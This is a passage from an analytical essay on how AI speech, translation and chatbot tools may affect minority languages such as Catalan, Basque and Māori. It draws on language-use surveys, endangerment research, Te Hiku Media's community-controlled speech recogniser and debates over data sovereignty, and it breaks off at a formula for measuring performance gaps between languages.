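The test material was also easy. Results for most of the languages depend heavily on one collection of recordings in over a thousand languages, mainly of people reading religious texts aloud. On spontaneous speech in the newly added languages, the average error rate was 22.6%, or 47% when the researchers left the new recordings out of the training data.

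Newer work supports this. *MoLGE* (2026) describes a much smaller research model that covers 495 languages without using that religious collection, with an average error rate of 22%. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested leading systems on YouTube recordings and found they still struggled with everyday regional speech, even where they did well on standard tests. Its languages include Vietnamese, Thai and several regional forms of Arabic, which have far more data than most minority languages.

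Speakers can improve the results themselves, which may matter more than the headline number. Given ten recordings with transcripts, a version of Meta's system transcribed languages it had not been trained on with an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. Keren and colleagues also trained their smallest model further on single languages, using five to ten hours of speech each, which took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. The error rate fell from 10.4% to 2.9% for Upper Sorbian, a minority language in eastern Germany, but only from 33.5% to 32.5% for Eloyi, in Nigeria.

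Counts of languages in translation need the same care. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents another Meta system, which translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. By the paper's own standard, it understands just over 400 of them "sufficiently well", twice as many as earlier models. The paper also describes a "generation bottleneck", in which models often understand a language that they cannot write. This limits how much the technology can do against language shift, because a bilingual person could write to such a model in the minority language but would get a usable answer only in the dominant one.

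### Cheap dubbing, cheap lessons

When transcription, translation and synthetic speech all work in a language, developers can combine them. *La IA en el futur de les llengües europees no hegemòniques* (Cuesta, 2026), a study of Europe's smaller languages, describes an automatic dubbing system that the Catalan association Softcatalà is testing. One program separates the voices in a video from the other sound, and others work out who is speaking and transcribe the words. Another program translates the transcript into Catalan, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Softcatalà built the system largely from existing tools. Such a system could dub videos that no broadcaster would pay actors to dub into Catalan.

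Cuesta also expects cheaper subtitles, audiobooks, exercises and conversation practice, and mentions a television series in Sami that Sweden's public broadcaster made with generative AI and Sami children. Speech tools could help most with languages that few of their speakers can read, such as Mandinka, because they could let people use the language regularly on a phone for the first time. All this depends on earlier spending on data, since in Cuesta's view AI cannot create a language where there is no digital base.

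The main objection is that people may not use a tool just because it is available. Official support did not keep Nynorsk in use online. Moorkens and Jannet (2026) make a related point in *Translation and data ethics*, where digital language equality requires both technology and a supportive context, including schools, laws, funding and an economy that uses the language. Giving a community a language model improves only the technology. Some communities also do not want outside companies to build the technology, as the Māori case shows.

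The tools also may not reach the people who matter most for passing the language on. Many of the uses on Cuesta's list serve learners. Where schools already produce many speakers who seldom use the language, as in the Basque Country, a better tutor might only produce more of them. Learners also have trouble noticing a tutor's mistakes, and may take Spanish constructions in a model's Basque for good Basque. Dubbed cartoons are more promising because they reach small children at home, where Basque-speaking parents now compete with Spanish-language television.

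### Ostler's argument from translation

The most ambitious version of the optimistic case concerns incentives. Nicholas Ostler, a linguist who chaired the Foundation for Endangered Languages, made it in his 2010 book *The Last Lingua Franca* and restated it in a 2012 essay of the same title. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Children acquire a mother tongue without any motive. People learn a lingua franca, a language for dealing with speakers of other languages, deliberately and for a purpose.
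2. A lingua franca therefore declines when its purposes fall away, unless it finds a new purpose or becomes a mother tongue.
3. English owes its position to British and American power, which other countries are overtaking, and most people who learn it do not bring it into their families.
4. No other language is likely to take its place, because its rivals are each strong mainly in one region.
5. People prefer to use their own language, and will use technology to avoid having to use another.
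6. Machine translation will become available to everyone, so nobody will have a practical need to learn a foreign language.

Ostler concludes that English will be the last lingua franca, and that after it people will speak and write whichever language comes most easily to them. He states the fifth premise most directly in an interview, Five Books' *The best books on The History and Diversity of Language*. In an earlier paper, *The Jungle Is Neutral* (Ostler 2009), he applies the argument to minority languages, suggesting that translation may extend their use and status.

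His main precedent is Latin, which lost its role after printing arrived, without any single language replacing it. Printing had seemed bound to favour Latin, since everyone who knew it could read and its readers lived all over Europe. But publishers found they could sell more books close to home, to people who read only the local language.

When the book appeared, critics doubted that machine translation would ever be good enough. In *Tongues Twisted*, a review in *The New Republic*, Marsh thought machines would miss jokes, idioms and subtext and would be of little use in personal conversation. This objection is now much weaker for large languages, but it still holds for most of the languages in Meta's system.

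A more serious problem is that the argument is about English as a foreign language, while minority speakers mostly face a dominant language they have known since childhood. A girl in Girona picks up Spanish from television and the playground, where it is the mother tongue of many of her classmates, without first weighing its uses. Ostler himself says that once children grow up with a language, its survival no longer depends on the rules that apply to a lingua franca. Translation can therefore remove a reason to learn Spanish without affecting whether she learns it.

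The Latin precedent is not entirely encouraging, because the languages that gained from Latin's decline were those of states. In 1539 the French king required official documents to be in French, and French later displaced Basque and Flemish within France. If English declines in the same way, Spanish and Mandarin may gain more than Catalan and Uyghur.

Translation could still change which language bilingual people use, even if it does not change which ones they know. If a company translated incoming letters automatically, Catalan speakers who now write to it in Spanish for the sake of its staff could write in Catalan. But companies and offices would have to adopt translation for this. Ostler, in *The Language Perspective*, concedes that people have mainly used it instead to read foreign texts in their own language. He adds that translation and language-learning tools both tend to favour the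 already dominant language.

The journalist Lane Greene argued that young Europeans were learning English faster than translation could make it unnecessary. Ostler (2018) replied in *The Great Debate 2* that more teaching only adds supply, and that without demand it is "like pushing on a string". This also applies to his own case, because a speech system for 1,600 languages only adds supply too.

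### Who stops learning whose language

Translation may also remove the reason for other people to learn the minority language. The economist Lawrence Summers questioned whether learning another language was still worth the investment for everyone, given the progress of machine translation. *How English's Global Dominance Fails Us* disputes his view. If only practical uses count, learning a minority language is often not worth the investment for speakers of a dominant one. Marsh notes that people learn Danish or Catalan largely to engage with their speakers and culture. Translation does not replace that motive, but few newcomers to a region learn its language only for its literature.

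Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer to Bilbao values knowing Spanish at 100 and Basque at 30, and that learning either takes effort worth 20. Both are worth learning. If translation halves the value of knowing any language, Spanish is still worth the effort at 50, but Basque, at 15, is not. Translation technology was supposed to free people from the dominant language, but here it makes them give up the minority language first.

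The net effect of translation probably differs between languages. It could let people use their own language more if most of them live among other speakers and need the dominant language mainly to deal with offices and companies. But if a language depends on newcomers learning it, as Catalan does in Barcelona, translation could deprive it of more speakers than it helps to keep.

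## The case that schools, migration and families decide

Sceptics doubt an assumption shared by the friction argument and the optimists' reply, that AI can change which languages people speak. Minority languages were losing speakers long before computers, because schools taught in the dominant language, people moved to places where others spoke it, and parents raised their children in it. By the time a bilingual woman in Bilbao opens a chatbot, these forces have largely determined which languages she knows and whom she can speak them with.

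Most of the research behind this view predates chatbots, so sceptics infer from the strength of the other causes that AI is a minor one. This inference is sounder in some places than in others.

### Schools and roads

The broadest evidence comes from a statistical study of 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken today. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) measured endangerment on the EGIDS scale, condensed to seven steps, and tested 51 possible predictors, including number of native speakers, official status, income, inequality and climate. Neighbouring and related languages tend to share conditions, so treating each as an independent case would exaggerate the evidence. Bromham and colleagues corrected for both kinds of similarity, selected predictors on one part of the data and checked them on the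 rest. A later review, *Language endangerment*, explains that the tropics have many small languages and many poor countries, so without such corrections poverty can look like a cause of endangerment when it is not.

Five factors consistently predicted language endangerment worldwide. The strongest was a small number of native speakers. Languages were also more endangered where neighbouring languages were endangered, where roads were denser and where people had spent more years at school. Languages that bordered on many others were less endangered, which suggests that contact with another language is not harmful in itself. Rivers and mountains, which also affect how easily people meet, had no consistent effect. Bromham and colleagues therefore suggest that roads matter because they connect remote communities to towns, commerce and central government.

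Schooling predicted endangerment much better than income or life expectancy did, so it is probably not just a sign of economic development. One weakness is that the schooling figures are national averages, but a local study in northern Australia found the same pattern within one Indigenous community. A national policy of teaching in minority languages was not associated with lower endangerment. Such policies have very different aims. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, used children's home languages mainly to help them move into English.

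Schools can also help a minority language. The economist Di Paolo found that Catalonia's switch to bilingual schooling significantly increased spoken Catalan among native Spanish speakers. *Linguistic Skills and the Intergenerational Transmission of Language*, which studies the same reform, presents a theory in which making a second language easier to learn also changes which language parents speak to their children.

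The worldwide study cannot show that AI matters less than schooling. Its best model explains 34% of the variation in endangerment, and its 51 predictors include no measure of television, phones or the internet. The study also leaves out much of history, such as massacres and the punishment of children for speaking their language.

Its forecast supports the sceptics better. Bromham and colleagues predict that, without intervention, at least 1,500 languages will lose their last native speakers by the end of the century. They calculated this only from languages that parents had already stopped passing on fully, using the ages of the remaining speakers. These families changed language before chatbots existed, so AI did not cause the losses, though it might help to prevent some of them.

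### Catalan before chatbots

Catalonia has surveyed language use every five years since 2003. Abellà's evidence for the decline of Catalan comes from these surveys, which also show when the decline happened. The Catalan government's language department (Departament de Política Lingüística) and the region's statistics institute (Idescat) ran the latest round, which they describe in *Enquesta d’usos lingüístics de la població EULP 2023* (2025). They drew a random sample from the population register, stratified by area, and obtained answers from 8,682 people aged 15 or over between September 2023 and April 2024. About 48% answered by telephone, 43% online and the rest in person. Torrijos (2025), in *Resultats principals de l’Enquesta d’usos lingüístics de la població 2023*, gives the margin of error as about one percentage point. The official response rate of 96.5% is the number of interviews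 divided by the 9,000 planned, so it does not show how many people refused. The answers are also self-reported and may differ from what people actually do.

The share of people who mainly use Catalan fell from 46% to 32.6% in two steps, although Catalan News' *Barcelona area drives decline in Catalan use* (2025) calls the decline steady. The share had dropped to 35.6% by 2008, stayed near 36% for a decade and fell again after 2018. Immigration was high during both drops. ChatGPT appeared only ten months before the survey's latest round of interviews began. The survey cannot show whether chatbots have had an effect since then, and the next round is not due until 2028.

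Migration is the usual explanation, and Ara's *The social use of Catalan* (2025) gives it for the latest drop. The share of residents born abroad rose from 9.3% in 2003 to 22.5% in 2023, and only 4.1% of them mainly use Catalan. Over the same period, however, the share born in other parts of Spain fell from 24.7% to 14.6%, and few of them mainly use Catalan either (9.9%). People born in Catalonia, of whom 50.9% mainly use Catalan, went only from 66% to 63% of the population. Applying the 2023 rates of use to the population of each year shows how much the change in the mix could explain:

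2003 population: 0.66 × 50.9 + 0.247 × 9.9 + 0.093 × 4.1 ≈ 36.4%

2023 population: 0.63 × 50.9 + 0.146 × 9.9 + 0.225 × 4.1 ≈ 34.4%

The second result is higher than the survey's 32.6% because the population shares include children under 15. The two results differ by about two points, but the actual decline was more than thirteen, so most of it must have come from people within these groups using Catalan less. Among people born in Catalonia, the share who mainly use Catalan fell from 55.4% to 50.9% between 2018 and 2023 alone, according to Ara's *The state of Catalan, in 9 charts* (2025). The share who use Catalan and Spanish equally rose from 9.2% to 12.6%, so most of the change was towards using both languages.

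Migration probably explains much of this too, but indirectly. In 2021, one resident in six had been born in Catalonia to two parents from elsewhere. Other residents now meet more people who do not speak Catalan, and adapt to them. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* (2025) reports from the same survey that when people who can speak Catalan start a conversation in it and are answered in Spanish, 70% switch to Spanish and only 13% continue in Catalan. Even among those who mainly use Catalan, only 25% continue in it. Twenty years earlier, the overall share who did so was 18.5%, according to apd.cat's *Only 15% of citizens always speak Catalan with their friends*.

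People adapt in both directions, since 74% of Catalan speakers who start a conversation in Spanish change to Catalan if the other person answers in it. But almost everyone in Catalonia speaks Spanish and only 80.4% speak Catalan, so the habit of adapting favours Spanish. This habit, in which chatbots play no part, also leaves newcomers with few chances to practise Catalan. The *Informe EULP23 a Catalunya*, by Catalonia's academy of sciences and humanities, the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, partly blames Catalan speakers' own habits for the small number of people born elsewhere who mainly use Catalan.

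The survey gives less support to the claim that families decide. Catalan is losing ground even though families are passing it on. The share of people who speak Catalan to their children is seven points higher than the share who spoke it with their mothers. In older generations, more people mainly use Catalan than learned it first at home, so the language gained speakers after childhood, but the Institut d'Estudis Catalans finds that the two groups are almost equal in size among people aged 15 to 29. Catalan is now weak outside the home, in friendships, shops and workplaces, and the friction argument concerns some of these settings.

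### What television did for minority languages

Television raised similar hopes and fears. Krauss, a linguist who worked on Alaskan languages, called it "cultural nerve gas", while people in Wales, Ireland and Scotland campaigned for channels in their own languages. Fishman thought that media in a minority language could do little if parents did not speak it to their children. Volgger and Röggla (2024) note in *The Role of Unique Minority Language Media in Language Maintenance* that Fishman gave media little weight in his 1991 model and remained sceptical later.

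Fishman gives his reasons most clearly in *Maintaining Languages*, a 1995 speech about institutions in general. Children acquire a mother tongue at home, through close, informal contact with people who use it all day. A school, church or ministry follows a programme and seldom brings generations together, so it can teach a language for centuries without anyone raising children in it. His example is Hebrew, which became a mother tongue again only when a breakaway group built a new way of life around it. In Ireland, 75 years of work by schools and government raised the share of people who understood Irish to two-thirds, but the share with Irish as their mother tongue meanwhile fell from 5% to 3%.

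Research on Gaelic television in Scotland broadly supports his view. Burmeister (2008), in *Television as saviour for endangered languages?*, sent questionnaires to five schools with Gaelic-medium teaching and received answers from 128 pupils aged 12 to 17. About half watched Gaelic programmes, and 72% of those who answered the question thought the programmes helped them learn. But only 10% said they discussed the programmes entirely or mostly in Gaelic, while 67% used mostly or only English. With friends, 62% always spoke English.

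The survey was small and did not follow pupils over time. Pupils also had little to watch, since Scotland had no full Gaelic channel yet, and some teenagers found the programmes childish. After BBC ALBA opened in 2008, its broadcaster commissioned research that found more enthusiasm. MG ALBA (2017) reports that nine in ten Gaelic learners watched the channel and that almost half of those motivated to learn credited Gaelic media. These were learners, not parents deciding what to speak at home. Volgger and Röggla find wide agreement among researchers that the effect of such media on a language's survival is hard to prove. The Basque, Ladin and Upper Sorbian media professionals they interviewed mainly saw their work as giving existing speakers a place to use the language and develop its vocabulary.

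Television has been better at teaching people a language from outside. EUI's *Foreign media, migration and language* describes a study of Albanians in neighbouring municipalities, some of which received Italian television and some of which did not because obstacles blocked the signal. Access to the programmes improved people's Italian. The result shows that television can change which languages people know, although learning Italian does not mean giving up Albanian.

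Fishman's argument is about what can revive a language, but something too weak to revive one may still be strong enough to harm it. For example, Irish schools did not bring Irish back into most homes, yet French-only schools helped to drive Basque out of the home. The failure of Gaelic television to get teenagers speaking Gaelic is therefore good evidence against the optimists, but we can infer little from it about whether a chatbot that works better in English could draw people away from Gaelic.

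### Whether a voluntary shift is a wrong

Some linguists go further and argue that language shift is often a reasonable choice that outsiders have no right to regret. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged argued this in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992), a reply to colleagues who had called on linguists to save threatened languages. He had worked in Kenya with a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers. The man smiled as he said that his teenage sons spoke only Swahili, and he was proud that they had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong.

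Salikoko Mufwene, a linguist at the University of Chicago, argues that speakers adapt to the economy they live in, and that a language declines as a side effect of many such adaptations. In his view, urging people to keep a language while the jobs that used it disappear means asking them to make a sacrifice for the sake of linguistic diversity. Campaigners who want a language to survive have to change the conditions that make it useless to its speakers. His account suggests that a Galician who drafts job applications in Castilian because an AI model writes them better in that language is acting sensibly.

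One difficulty is that the people who choose to give up a language are not always the ones who bear the loss. Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Scottish Gaelic, replied to Ladefoged in 1993 that grandchildren often regret what their grandparents gave up. A family that has stopped speaking a language usually can't recover it through classes.

Political philosophers who write about linguistic justice object that speakers make this choice under conditions they did not choose. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka points out that a state can do without an official religion but not without a language, because it has to run schools, courts and offices in one. The language it picks gains an advantage, and its speakers never have to choose between their language and their prospects, as minority speakers do. Kymlicka concludes that justice may require protecting the minority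 language, to offset a disadvantage its speakers did not cause.

Alan Patten, in *Equal Recognition* (2014), is more willing to accept decline. He thinks justice requires fair background conditions, under which public institutions give each language comparable support in proportion to its speakers, but does not guarantee any language's survival. If people still give up a language under those conditions, in his view, nobody has wronged them. His standard resembles Chang's definition of marginalisation, which uses equal support as its baseline. But support in proportion to speakers would not produce equally good AI. Much of the cost of building a model for a language does not depend on how many people speak it, so a language with a tenth of the speakers and a tenth of the money would probably still get a worse model.

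In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), Philippe Van Parijs argues that people in a mixed group tend to choose the language that the least able member knows best, so that nobody is left out. The Catalan survey fits this pattern closely. Each switch to Spanish is polite, but together these switches deprive Catalan of its place in public life. Van Parijs would let a language community make its language the medium of schools and public institutions in its own territory, so that newcomers have a reason to learn it. Newcomers would then lose some of their freedom to choose.

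Ladefoged asked whether an outsider may blame the father, whereas the philosophers ask whether the state treated him fairly. The answer to both questions can be no, and the second answer matters more for policy. So a Catalan speaker's free choice to use Spanish with a chatbot does not show that the conditions behind it were fair.

### Where this leaves room for AI

Even if schools, migration and families have done most of the damage so far, AI could still affect the outcome. Near the tipping point in the Abrams–Strogatz equation, a small loss of status can move a language from growth to decline. Catalonia's timing test also cannot show what will happen to a language that earlier causes have already weakened.

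Like a road, a chatbot can give people in a remote village access to shops, officials and information in the dominant language. It does not bring outsiders to live there or take young people to the city, so its effect should be smaller than a road's. But it can reach places that have a phone signal and no good road.

A stronger objection to the sceptics' view is that people use AI in the settings sceptics call decisive. Pupils at a Catalan-medium school may do their homework with a chatbot in Spanish, while official statistics still count the school as Catalan-medium. An employer may stop asking for staff who write good Basque because a model can translate their Spanish. In both cases AI would affect language shift through schooling or work. If a later study like Bromham and colleagues' included years of schooling as a predictor but didn't measure AI use, it could attribute part of AI's effect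 to schools.

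## The case that control of the models matters most

Pupils who do their homework with a chatbot also learn from it what good Catalan or Māori looks like, a standard its developer set by choosing the text used to train it and the tests used to evaluate it. Some researchers, many of whom work with Indigenous peoples, therefore think the number of languages a model covers is the wrong measure. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, argue that adding languages and examples does not settle who collects the data, who sets a system's aims and who benefits from it.

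This view combines a moral claim with a prediction. The moral claim is that speakers should have authority over their language's data and models, whatever this does to the number of speakers. The prediction is that people will keep using a language longer if they have this authority. One can accept the moral claim and doubt the prediction, which has much less evidence behind it.

### Languages as data

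Steven Bird, a computational linguist in northern Australia, spent years building apps to record endangered languages. He came to doubt much of that work after living and working in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird 2020) explains why. Bird disputes the common reasoning in his field that if linguists record a language and engineers train systems on the recordings, those systems will help the community revive the language. He found little evidence, after 25 years, that documenting languages had helped to save them, and researchers had not systematically tested whether speech technology improves a language's chances of survival.

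Bird also thinks such projects can do harm. Australian governments denigrated Aboriginal languages, and children were punished for speaking them. In his view, a project that treats a language as raw data repeats part of this history because it again bypasses the people with authority over the language. One speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, or contact with speakers. The scientist wanted a method that would work automatically on any language, which engineers call a "zero resource" problem even when there are speakers they could ask.

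Bird would start from what a community has already decided to do. Outsiders would support that plan, and would judge a project partly by how much of the money went to Indigenous participants and whether they could keep the product running after the funding ended. An Australian survey found that most people cared more about a connection with their language and culture than about becoming proficient. Bird also suggests working first on the languages people use with outsiders, including local varieties of English, since speakers already use those for most of what language technology does. He warns that people easily slip back into the dominant language if a tool in the minority language only repeats what they can already do in the dominant one. If he is right, even a chatbot that worked equally well in both languages might not keep people using the minority language.

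The harm Bird describes is plausible, but he infers it from history and from his own experience, without comparing projects that communities controlled with projects they did not. His advice also suits some minority languages better than others. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird 2022) distinguishes standardised languages from local and contact languages, although engineers tend to call them all "under-resourced". Catalan and Basque are standardised, and organisations such as Accent Obert want much the same tools that Spanish has.

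### Concepts carried over from another language

A system can cover a language and still make it hard to say things in that language's own terms. Khanna and Li take this argument from Helm and colleagues, who in 2024 called the problem "language modelling bias". The bias is part of a system's design, and more data alone does not remove it. It favours certain languages, so speakers of other languages have to simplify or adapt what they say.

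Words for relatives are a simple example. In Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people, a man calls his elder brother *tuakana* and his younger brother *teina*, while a woman calls any brother *tungāne*. A program that translates "my brother" from English has to guess whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and, for a man, which brother is older. Hungarian also has separate everyday words for elder and younger brothers, and machine translators have turned "my brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian that means "my elder brother is three years younger than me".

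Linking two languages through a third can erase a distinction that both of them make. Swahili and Japanese each have one word for cooked rice and another for uncooked rice, but a dictionary that links the two languages through the English word "rice" loses the difference. Koch and Giunchiglia describe a database designed to avoid this, Giunchiglia's own Universal Knowledge Core. It attaches each language's words to shared concepts, so languages don't have to be linked through English.

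Khanna and Li call the outcome an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, because it leaves a community without the means to make its experience understood. Yet one of their own examples suggests that a community may well need some vocabulary from outside. A model cannot help a pupil discuss science in isiZulu if the isiZulu text it learned from has no words for dinosaurs or evolution. On the control view, the community should decide which words to adopt, and it might want to keep its kinship terms while taking foreign ones for biology.

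It is less clear how far the argument applies to chatbots. A model trained on plenty of Hungarian can learn the words for brothers from the way people use them, and can prompt the user to specify which brother they mean. The risk should be greater where a model has little text in a language and fills the gaps from a larger one. It should be small between Catalan and Spanish, whose words for family and food make much the same distinctions.

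### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, has put much of the control view into practice. It dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five Māori iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Te Hiku researchers Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, puts the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000 and the number of people able to hold a conversation at 190,000. Since the 1990s the station has broadcast interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, so that listeners could hear how they spoke.

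In 2013 the elders agreed to put the archive online. Te Hiku built its own platform because the global ones required it to sign over certain rights, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article published by the chip maker Nvidia. About 20 Māori radio stations came to use the platform. The archive held around 1,000 hours of native speakers, more than the station had time to transcribe by hand, so in 2016 Te Hiku began work on speech recognition.

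Te Hiku first explained the plan to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This produced too little speech, and none from children or learners, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which gave it more than 300 hours of speech with matching text.

Duncan and colleagues trained their first model on nearly 400 hours of such recordings. Because Māori speakers often mix the language with English, they later trained a bilingual model from scratch. It has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million in the large versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The word error rate, which is like the character error rate but counts whole words, fell from 27% for the first model to 10% for the bilingual one. Lee reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes the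 two languages. These figures don't measure whether anyone speaks more Māori because of the tool.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Te Hiku measured the 10% on its own test because it considered FLEURS, a widely used one, unfit for Māori. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences that professional translators translated into many languages. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work. They found grammatical mistakes typical of learners, and "heavy" traffic translated with a word for physical or emotional weight. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly.

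Te Hiku's test, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers, recorded mainly in interviews and at community meetings. Its most important part contains the speech of four people born before 1930, who mostly learned Māori in homes without English. Restoring the sound of their speech was the project's main aim. As the model improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the model was deteriorating.

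The model also lost a little accuracy on younger native speakers and on mixed speech, and Te Hiku accepted the loss. Another group could reasonably have decided otherwise, since Duncan and colleagues expect younger speakers and learners to be the main users. They also acknowledge that the test favours the northern variety of Māori. Outsiders cannot check the 10% figure because Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's authority over it.

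### Guardianship and the dispute over Whisper

Te Hiku Media shares its data and tools under the Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. People who contribute recordings make Te Hiku Media their guardian, and Lee writes that it may use the recordings only for the benefit of the Māori people. An ordinary open licence gives everyone the same permission, but Te Hiku Media objects that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from such public goods, so opening access would amount to a new, digital colonisation. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a New Zealand government lab, with Te Hiku's permission, made the licence the default for Māori cultural content.

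OpenAI did not ask Te Hiku for permission when it built Whisper, which it trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released in September 2022. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is only 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model. Te Hiku's staff responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues 2023). They ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result to everyone (quoted in Willison 2023).

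Their objection would stand even if Whisper handled Māori well. According to a summary of the critique, Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English, cut its error rate considerably and still refused to use it in production. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that global companies set a low standard for Māori pronunciation, but that the bigger problem was the absence of proficient speakers among the people building the tools.

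### Māori language technology in 2026

Te Hiku's largest programme, Papa Reo, aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports that the New Zealand government put NZ$13 million into it. The money covers seven years from 2020, so it is close to running out. The 2026 budget set aside NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, not for language models. Potaka (2026), in *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*, presents this money as support for new programmes, staff and adaptation to digital media.

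Other Māori projects have joined Te Hiku's. University of Auckland's *Technologies a boost for te reo Māori learning* (2025) describes a pronunciation coach, made with Te Hiku's involvement, that gives learners instant feedback. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes a synthetic voice that Keegan and Eng built for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They used less than eight hours of good recordings, though developers usually recommend hundreds. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech’s values* (2026) reports that the voice's word error rate, used here to measure intelligibility, is 6.78% and that the chosen software can run offline on a local machine.

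Some Māori institutions work with the large companies. In 2026 the Māori Language Commission worked with Google so that Google Maps would pronounce place names properly, and its chief executive called the result an "exciting tool" (Te Ao Māori News, *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps*, 2026). In November the technologist Amber Craig took the opposite view at an Indigenous technology summit, arguing that Māori data should stay under Māori control, away from companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026).

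### What control requires

Consent has to come before training, because developers cannot easily remove a language from a finished model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working out with Māori how their data could be used, then retraining and re-releasing Whisper without it. Developers would have had to retrain the whole model to remove 0.2% of the training audio.

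Consent to collection does not give speakers any say over the result. Chang predicts that, given equally good data and models, communities with real authority over evaluation and correction will find and fix more culturally important errors. Te Hiku's marking of FLEURS supports the prediction about finding errors, since fluent speakers saw mistakes that the makers' checks had missed. Fixing errors takes more power than a critic has. Te Hiku could publish the mistakes, but it could not make other developers correct the test or stop using it.

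Speakers can also take part in every stage of a project and still lose control of how its data are used. Koch and Giunchiglia point to a translation project for African languages in which speakers contributed their knowledge of spelling, dialect and usage. The project's data were open to everyone, so any company could exploit them without giving anything back. Limits on reuse are meant to prevent this. One set of conditions published by RNZ bars any reuse of the recordings beyond what the parties have agreed, and provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and old names. Such conditions bind only those who accept them, so they do not stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere on the web.

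Khanna and Li want developers to share the economic value of models with the communities whose data they used. For a small language, the payments could be tiny. If payment followed the share of training data, Māori would be due 0.2% of whatever Whisper earns, and OpenAI lets anyone download it for free. Control over how a model uses their language may matter more to speakers than a share of the revenue.

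### Disagreement, exclusion and scale

Critics of community control ask who the community is. Bird concedes that "no community speaks with a single voice", and that an outsider who builds relationships can end up serving one clan or gatekeeper. The Māori Language Commission and Te Hiku have made different choices about large companies, and five northern tribes cannot speak for all Māori. The dispute over Tibetan is sharper, with rival models built in China and in exile. Supporters can reply that somebody has to decide what counts as good Māori, and that a company in California has a weaker claim than either institution. That is a fair answer on who should decide, but it offers no way to settle a dispute between two Māori bodies or to help a speaker who disagrees with both. Several projects can exist side by side, as the Waikato voice does, but each then has less money and data.

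Another worry is that restrictions will leave a language out of the models most people use. If OpenAI had removed Māori from Whisper, people using apps built on it would have had to dictate in English. Te Hiku offers its own transcription service, Kaituhi, but having to open a separate service also makes dictating in Māori less convenient. Defenders of guardianship answer that poor support harms a language too. Duncan and colleagues argue that faulty sentences in public datasets harm the language because anyone can reproduce them. A guardian can also license data to a large developer on agreed terms instead of refusing access.

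Withholding recordings may not keep a language out of a model. OpenAI included Māori without Te Hiku's archive, using what it found on the web. If the best recordings stay private, large models may learn from worse ones, and most users will get poorer results. The trade-off depends on the language. For one with very few recordings, a single archive may determine how good any model can be, which gives its guardians bargaining power. Catalan speakers have much less to withhold because so much Catalan text is already public, and they could gain more from a say in how models are evaluated.

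Small teams also struggle to keep up. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media 2023) the station describes itself as "a small team" that cannot answer every request. Its grant averages less than NZ$2 million a year. Although it controls its data, it is not independent, because it trained its models on eight Nvidia processors with Nvidia's free software and relies on the government for much of its money. These resources may be enough for narrow tasks, since its recogniser is small and the Waikato voice was built from only a few hours of speech.

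Chatbots are harder, because they need broad knowledge as well as a command of the language. A community can adapt an open model, as researchers did for Basque, and choose the added text and the tests, but it inherits whatever the model learned before. It cannot retrain a commercial chatbot that runs only on its owner's servers. Speakers who want to change how such a chatbot uses their language have to persuade the company, which gains few customers from a small language.

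## How much worse models are in minority languages, and whether the gap is closing

The friction argument depends on models being so much worse in minority languages that people switch, and the optimists' argument depends on that gap shrinking. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models answered multiple-choice questions almost as well in Scottish Gaelic as in English, although many cheaper models did much worse in Gaelic. Speech recognition lagged behind text, and even the strongest models still failed at many tasks in Tibetan and Mongolian.

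### How to measure a gap

Researchers measure the performance gap by giving a model the same tasks in two languages and comparing the scores. The easiest way is to translate an existing test, but a translated question may be clumsy, or easier or harder than the original. Ireland's final school exam, the Leaving Certificate, is a better source because it has the same questions in English and Irish. *IRLBench* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2025) uses 850 questions in each language from the 2024 exams, in twelve subjects from physics to history. Six models wrote full answers, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer right or wrong using the official marking scheme.

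A gap can be a difference in points or a share of the score in the dominant language:

relative gap = (dominant-language score − minority-language score) / dominant-language score

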